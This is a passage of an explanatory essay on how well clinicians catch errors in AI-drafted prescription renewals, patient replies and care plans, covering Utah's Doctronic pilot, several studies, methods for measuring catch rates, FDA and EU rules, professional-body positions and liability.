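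The office considered requiring access to the patient's full medical record but recommended only that Doctronic encourage it. It argued that clinicians often handle ordinary renewals with limited information too, since a covering clinician may work through a queue of requests with little review of recent results. It also said that a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, because an estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

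These are fair points, but according to the same memorandum, missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. The office also argued that access to the full record would add only modest safety, partly because a physician reviews every renewal. That is less convincing, since a physician who reads only the AI's interview and the pharmacy record can't see the missing creatinine result either.

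### Drafted replies in working inboxes

Clinicians have used AI-drafted replies to patients for longer than AI-drafted renewals, and they don't use most of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies, including several live deployments of GPT-4. In three of these deployments, clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the deployment with 17.5% use, the rate rose to 35.8% in a later period, after nurses had joined the physicians. Clinicians there used only 2.6% of drafts as written or with little editing.

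*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger set of 35 studies on AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, few clinicians adopted the drafts, and those who did nearly always edited them before sending.

The low rate of draft use in live deployments is no better a measure of caught errors than a high agreement rate. It looks much safer than the result from the simulated inbox, in which at least 35% of physicians sent each erroneous draft unedited. But clinicians in the live deployments could write their own reply from scratch, and they presumably kept the drafts that looked good, which may include well-written replies that fail to mention a possible blood clot. They also discarded drafts for reasons unrelated to safety, such as an odd tone or irrelevant content. The simulation showed that a high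 rate of editing is not a better measure either.

The effects on time are also hard to interpret. In one live deployment, with 9,621 drafts, the time clinicians spent reading or writing showed no change, though they reported less exhaustion. In another, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and sent longer replies. The extra time may have gone to careful checking, or there may just have been more text to read.

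Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. Dartmouth researchers compared AI-written replies with what clinicians wrote. The AI replies were often too long, omitted follow-up questions or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The researchers also tested drafts from versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

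The study includes a clear example of a physician catching an omission in real use. A 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. Her physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A fact-checking program would have found no false statement in the draft, and the physician had to think of the missing question herself.

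The Dartmouth analysis also mainly measures agreement, because it treats the clinician's reply as the standard. An AI that added a useful warning the physician had forgotten could lose points for it. The researchers also trained models to match what individual physicians would write, which they report improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%. Such drafts would probably save time, but fewer edits could also mean that physicians recognise their own style and read less closely. The team has not yet measured how long physicians spend editing.

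### A trial that looked for copied assessments

The best evidence that clinicians do not simply adopt AI suggestions comes from two hospitals in western China. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot called PreA. The chatbot, which ran on a small version of GPT-4, asked about symptoms and wrote a report with a possible diagnosis and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report just before the consultation.

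Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes after a chatbot interview, compared with 4.41 without one. The researchers then tested whether a program could tell from a physician's notes which patients had used the chatbot. If physicians had been copying the AI's assessments, the notes for the two groups should have differed. The program did about as well as chance, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.57. The researchers also found no significant difference in the notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

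Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence against direct adoption of AI content. It counts against wholesale copying, and it comes from real patients and busy physicians, which the experiments with planted errors lacked. It is much weaker evidence about rare mistakes. Suppose the AI's diagnosis was wrong for 5% of patients and physicians accepted half of those wrong diagnoses. Only 2.5% of the notes would change, and a program that compares all the notes would almost certainly miss the difference.

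The chatbot's reports substantially agreed with the physicians' notes on 66.7% of diagnoses and 70.7% of tests. They disagreed in fewer than 6% of cases, and in most of the rest the physician had left that part of the note blank. This could mean that physicians followed the chatbot, or that both recognised the same common illnesses. The notes from patients who did not use the chatbot can't be used to tell which, because there was no AI report to compare them with.

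The task also differed from signing a draft. The specialists met the patient and wrote their own note, so copying the AI took some effort. Fifteen seconds may have been too little time for the report to influence some physicians, although most of those who found the tool useful for decisions named its diagnostic suggestions as a valuable feature.

### When the clinician proposes and the AI checks

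Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, reversed the roles of clinician and AI. Its clinicians make the plan, and a tool called AI Consult checks it in the background. A green light means the tool found no problems, yellow means it has advice that the clinician may read, and red means it found a possible safety problem. The clinician must read about the problem before continuing, but she can still keep her plan.

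*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians who had an AI decision support tool with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who rated the records of a sample of these visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The tool used GPT-4o, whose developer, OpenAI, took part in the study.

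This is more informative about errors than the Utah data because the raters judged whether the plans were wrong, regardless of whether the clinician and the AI agreed. But the raters relied on the clinicians' notes, so some of the improvement could come from better notes. Patients reported similar outcomes with and without the tool, which is consistent with the randomized primary care trial mentioned earlier.

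If a clinician in Nairobi ignores a correct red light, the patient gets the plan she would have received without AI, but a physician in Utah who overlooks an error in a renewal lets through a mistake that the AI introduced. The Kenyan arrangement can still do harm when a clinician abandons a sound plan because of a bad alert, or takes a green light as proof that she has missed nothing. It also saves less labour, since a person still has to make every plan.

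### Why few reports of harm are weak evidence of safety

About three months into the Utah pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state's AI office. That is good news, but the reporting system would miss many injuries. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report adverse outcomes it becomes aware of. A patient who renews a blood-pressure drug, faints at home and breaks a hip may never connect the fall with the renewal, and the ambulance crew and surgeon have little reason to call Doctronic.

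Lawsuits are also a poor guide to AI errors so far. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, said there was no evidence of many liability claims of this kind. Claims can take years to reach a court, and a patient can't sue over an AI error that nobody has identified.

The agreement with Doctronic also requires monthly reports that include how often physicians agree with the AI's acceptances and denials. The state asks for examples from a random sample of cases, which could reveal some mistakes if someone reads them critically. But the figures the agreement lists do not include a catch rate.

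### How a clinic could measure its catch rate

The most direct way to measure whether physicians catch errors is to plant some in the live queue. Airport software already does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screener notices. A clinic could add prescription renewals for invented patients, some sound and some dangerous, and make sure that none can reach a pharmacy. The sound ones would show whether physicians make harmful edits to correct plans. Each planted error should first go through the clinic's automated checks.

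Planted errors have to be rare to keep reviewers from becoming unusually alert, so the test takes a long time. If reviewers catch 20 of 60 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 46%. At one planted error in 500 renewals, a clinic would need 30,000 renewals to plant 60 errors. A large health system could reach that number by pooling renewals across its physicians, but it would learn little about any one physician's catch rate.

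Another method is blinded re-review, in which a second physician independently reads the same plans without knowing what the first one decided. Here the clinic must include the plans that the first physician approved, which the Utah procedure did not. The overlap between the two physicians' findings then gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. If the first physician finds *a* real errors, the second finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is:

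**total errors = a × b ÷ m**

Suppose the first physician finds 12 errors and the second finds 15, including 6 that the first also found. The estimated total is 30. Together they found 21, so about 9 got past both, and the first physician's catch rate was 12 out of 30, or 40%.

The formula assumes that the two physicians miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, there are more errors than the formula estimates, and the true catch rate is lower. Giving the second physician more information than the first, such as the full medical record or a phone call with the patient, would reduce this problem. It would also uncover errors that can't be found in the pharmacy record.

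Review time is easier to collect, since the software can log how long each draft stays open and whether the physician opens the laboratory results. A physician who approves a blood thinner in four seconds can't have checked the patient's kidney function. But a longer time doesn't prove that the review was careful, since a physician who takes two minutes may have been interrupted by a phone call. If review times fall month after month while agreement rises, that would be a reason to plant errors in some drafts and see whether physicians catch them.

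Clinics also need to know what happens to patients after approval. They could check for hospital admissions, emergency visits and prescription changes after each renewal, without waiting for someone to complain. Serious harm is uncommon, so this also requires many patients. If 0.5% of patients on a blood thinner normally had a serious bleed within the study period, researchers would need about 4,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 1%.

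The groups also have to be comparable. People who renew prescriptions through an AI may be younger and healthier than average, or may have no regular doctor, and Utah's AI office acknowledges that it does not know how this self-selection affects the results. Randomly assigning willing patients to an AI-drafted or an ordinary renewal would solve this problem. It would also show whether easier renewals keep people on medicines they need, the main benefit Utah hopes for but has not yet been able to measure.

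## What laws and professional bodies ask of the clinician who signs

Whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software can depend on whether a clinician can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so companies can sell it without the agency's prior review. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exemption. The guidance is not binding, but companies can use it to judge which products the agency intends to regulate.

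### Software that a clinician can check

To qualify for the exemption, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as heart monitors.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions without replacing or directing her judgment.
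4. Its purpose includes letting her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Many of the rule-based checks described earlier can qualify. The FDA's examples include allergy and interaction warnings, alerts about duplicate tests, and a flag for low potassium when a physician orders the heart drug digoxin.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, which data it needs, and how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the screen show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. In one example, software that uses a lung patient's daily step count displays the date of the measurement. Our 74-year-old's physician would likewise need to see the date of the old creatinine result.

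However, the condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible, so a product could meet it even if most physicians signed its drafts without reading the reasons. The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to check whether their design meets the condition, but it does not ask for a catch rate.

The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. It warns that automation bias increases when a clinician has too little time to consider other information, so it excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from the exemption. A routine refill is not urgent in this sense, but a physician with a long queue of drafts can be just as short of time.

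### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA published the new guidance on January 6 and reissued it on January 29, replacing a version from September 2022. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, describes the updates as incremental, since the statute has not changed. Two of the changes affect drafted orders.

Software that recommends one specific treatment still fails the third condition, but the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

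It is unclear how far this policy covers order drafting. Several antibiotics might be reasonable for our patient, so a tool that drafts an order for one of them may not qualify. But the FDA's antibiotic example suggests that the agency will interpret the policy generously, because doctors often have a choice of antibiotics. Requiring a list of options would not necessarily be safer, since the radiologists who saw lists in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues repeated more of GPT-4's mistakes.

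The second change concerns urgent decisions. National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of the language under which software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third condition. Urgency now counts under the fourth condition instead, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). Software for urgent decisions is often still regulated as a device. For example, a tool that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is, while one that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease can benefit from the new policy on single answers.

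### Automation bias in European law

The European Union regulates more of this software. Under its device rules, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an assessment by an outside body, and AI that needs one counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

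Article 14 also requires companies to provide the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Awareness alone may not achieve much, judging by the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. When a system identifies people by their faces or other biometric data, the Act requires at least two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Article 14 has no similar rule for prescriptions.

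The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed these duties to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency triage of patients.

### Two professional bodies on oversight

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, published two frameworks in 2026 that differ in emphasis. The first, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (AMA, 2026), came out in August. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the association insisted on keeping doctors central to patient care and humans in the loop.

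The October framework, which is not binding, covers AI agents with clinical functions and leaves more room for change. Kallur, who summarises it in the National Law Review, quotes its central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Under the framework, a hospital should establish what the AI does, what evidence shows it can do this, what happens if it fails, what it may do and under what oversight, and who is responsible, and should review the evidence and the oversight regularly.

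Letting an AI earn authority through evidence seems sensible, provided the evidence is reliable. If a hospital relies on how often reviewers agree with the AI, careless approvals could earn the AI more authority. The hospital could avoid this by requiring evidence about reviewers too, testing whether they catch errors before it relies on their approvals.

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), whose members work on health data and software, is more sceptical of relying on the clinician's signature. In its *Proposed Policy Positions*, AMIA argues that a human in the loop is an adequate safeguard only if people with the right expertise have power at the right points in the system. Clinicians have years of medical training but little in computation, and they see only limited information during a visit.

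The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) divides oversight into four loops. Clinicians and patients help design the tool, clinicians accept or override its output, an institution decides where to deploy it, and someone monitors and updates it afterwards. AMIA's minimum conditions include labels like those on drugs, listing indications and contraindications, and explanations that people review, "not exclusively a secondary AI".

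A label that warned of missed follow-up tests could help a physician decide what to check. Some of the other conditions would probably help her less. Knowing which data trained the model, for instance, will not help her notice that this patient needs an INR test on the fourth day. AMIA also says that people generally regard decision support as lower-risk when a clinician mediates it. That is in some tension with its main argument, since a regulator who accepts the lower rating may be relying on the same review that AMIA considers insufficient.

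### The dispute over Utah's pilot

The physician's review has been central to the argument over Doctronic's prescription renewals. Utah allowed the 12-month pilot under its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which lets the state temporarily waive or modify some of its laws for companies that test AI. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked for the program to be suspended. According to TechTarget, the board's main medical argument is that a renewal is a clinical decision, for which the prescriber has to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and watch for side effects and new interactions.

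The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, and it pointed to the limits on what the AI may do. This answers part of the board's objection during phase one, but it does not defend the later phases. The physicians' 91% agreement with proposed renewals doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't measure the share of errors they caught.

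Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh made the separate argument in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. Technology Networks reports two questions of federal law that Gerke raised about the pilot. The first is whether the software is a medical device, which would typically need FDA review before use. The software does not appear to have had that review. The second is whether an AI may authorise a refill at all, since federal drug law requires authorisation by a prescriber, meaning a "practitioner licensed by law", which Gerke reads as a licensed human.

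The second objection is weakest in phase one, when a licensed physician approves each renewal, and becomes much stronger once the AI issues prescriptions alone. Doctronic would then also find it harder to claim the decision-support exemption, because no clinician would review the basis for a renewal before it took effect. Even now the exemption may not cover the whole product, since the FDA treats software as a device if it gives recommendations to patients.

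Gerke says the pilot "might be" breaking federal law and that the FDA has taken no enforcement action. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow AI to prescribe under certain conditions. This proposal to change the law fits Gerke's reading, although legislators also write bills to clarify existing law.

### Who is liable for a signed plan

In the United States, ordinary malpractice and product liability law generally applies to AI-drafted orders. An injured patient usually has to show that the physician fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague and that this caused the injury. The physician who signed is the prescriber, so she probably cannot defend herself just by saying that software wrote the order.

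Other parties may share the liability. A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of its employees, and it may be at fault itself if it bought an unsuitable tool or switched off an important alert. A patient can sue the software company, but courts have not consistently treated software as a product. The company may argue that it designed the tool for a physician to check, as the FDA's exemption requires.

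With few decided cases to go on, one can only estimate how a court would divide the blame. Suppose our patient takes the antibiotic with warfarin and bleeds:

- If the physician dismissed a correct interaction alert and ordered no INR test, the case against her is strong.
- If warfarin was missing from the medication list and the patient didn't mention it, she may have acted reasonably. Whoever failed to keep the list accurate could be liable instead.
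- If the AI's note promised an INR test but the software never created the order, the company and the hospital share in the failure. A court would still have to decide whether a careful physician would have compared the note with the orders.

According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the American Medical Association's House of Delegates adopted a policy on November 9 to seek legal protection for physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or not to follow its advice. Under the same policy, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective AI product harms a patient.

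This would leave a large gap, because an AI that is wrong in 1% of cases, as its maker disclosed, may not be legally defective, yet its errors will harm some of the patients whose physicians follow it. Protecting physicians who refuse its advice would also make it safer for them to reject a doubtful draft, but the law would then discourage them less from rejecting a sound draft than from approving a flawed one.

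Responsibility in Utah is also uncertain. TechTarget reports that Stanford professor Michelle Mello found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients. She also warned that a vendor may be able to substantially change a tool after it is accepted, without the scrutiny it first received. A physician could then sign drafts from software that behaves differently from the version her hospital evaluated.

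### Blame, recourse and the reason to check

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controls, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A physician who signs AI drafts can be in this position. If a proper check takes three minutes, 60 drafts need three hours, but a schedule that allows ten seconds per draft gives her only ten minutes. She signs the drafts, although the hospital sets her schedule and the software company decides what the screen displays. Experiments in which trained clinicians followed wrong advice suggest that more effort from her would not fully solve the problem.

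The reply is that somebody has to be answerable, a point that a clinician's commentary from Advisory Board (2026) makes about algorithms that present wrong answers as certain. A patient who can sue a named professional does not first have to work out whether the model, the interaction table or the medication list failed. The professional usually has insurance, and a licensing board can discipline her. If the hospital has to pay for her mistakes, it has a financial reason to give her better tools and more time.

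That incentive may be too weak. In a hypothetical example, a proper review costs $10 more per draft and catches one more serious error per 1,000 drafts, so each extra error caught costs $10,000. If such an error does $200,000 of harm to patients, the review prevents far more harm than it costs. But if only one error in 50 leads to a payment of that size, the hospital saves an average of $4,000 per error caught and loses money on the review. Many patients never learn that an AI error injured them, so the share of errors that leads to payment could be small.

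Liability can also discourage hospitals from measuring how many errors their physicians catch. If a hospital finds that its physicians catch only a third of planted errors, a patient's lawyer might use that finding as evidence. Legal protections for safety research cover some of these findings, but the scope of these protections varies.

Patients could have recourse without most of the blame falling on the physician if the hospital compensated them first and then recovered part of the cost from whoever was at fault. The AMA's October framework offers a reasonable way to divide responsibility, based on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. On those criteria, a physician who ignored a clear warning would bear much more responsibility than one who had ten seconds to review the plan and an incorrect medication list.

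### What the rules assume and what they measure

All these documents rely on human reviewers to some degree, but their assumptions about those reviewers differ.

| Document | Assumption about the reviewer | What someone has to measure or show |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | With enough time and information, a clinician can judge a recommendation independently | How the developer validated the software, with usability tests in some cases |
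| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A competent person who is aware of automation bias can override the system | That the design allows effective oversight, with no set measure of the overseer's performance |
| AMA framework for AI agents | The oversight needed depends on the evidence about the AI | The AI's performance, safety, benefit and suitability for the patients |
| AMIA's proposed positions | A clinician at the point of care cannot provide enough oversight alone | Clinical validation and performance after deployment |
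| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | Physicians' agreement is a useful sign that renewals are appropriate | Agreement rates and known adverse outcomes |

None of the five requires a catch rate or a count of harmful edits. AMIA comes closest to asking for research on either. It wants the federal government to test how people and AI work together in patient care, including the mental burden on clinicians.

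A practical first step would be for developers to plant a few errors in the drafts used in the FDA's usability tests. The agency already accepts that some developers need to test whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. Testing whether they also notice a wrong recommendation would be a modest extension.
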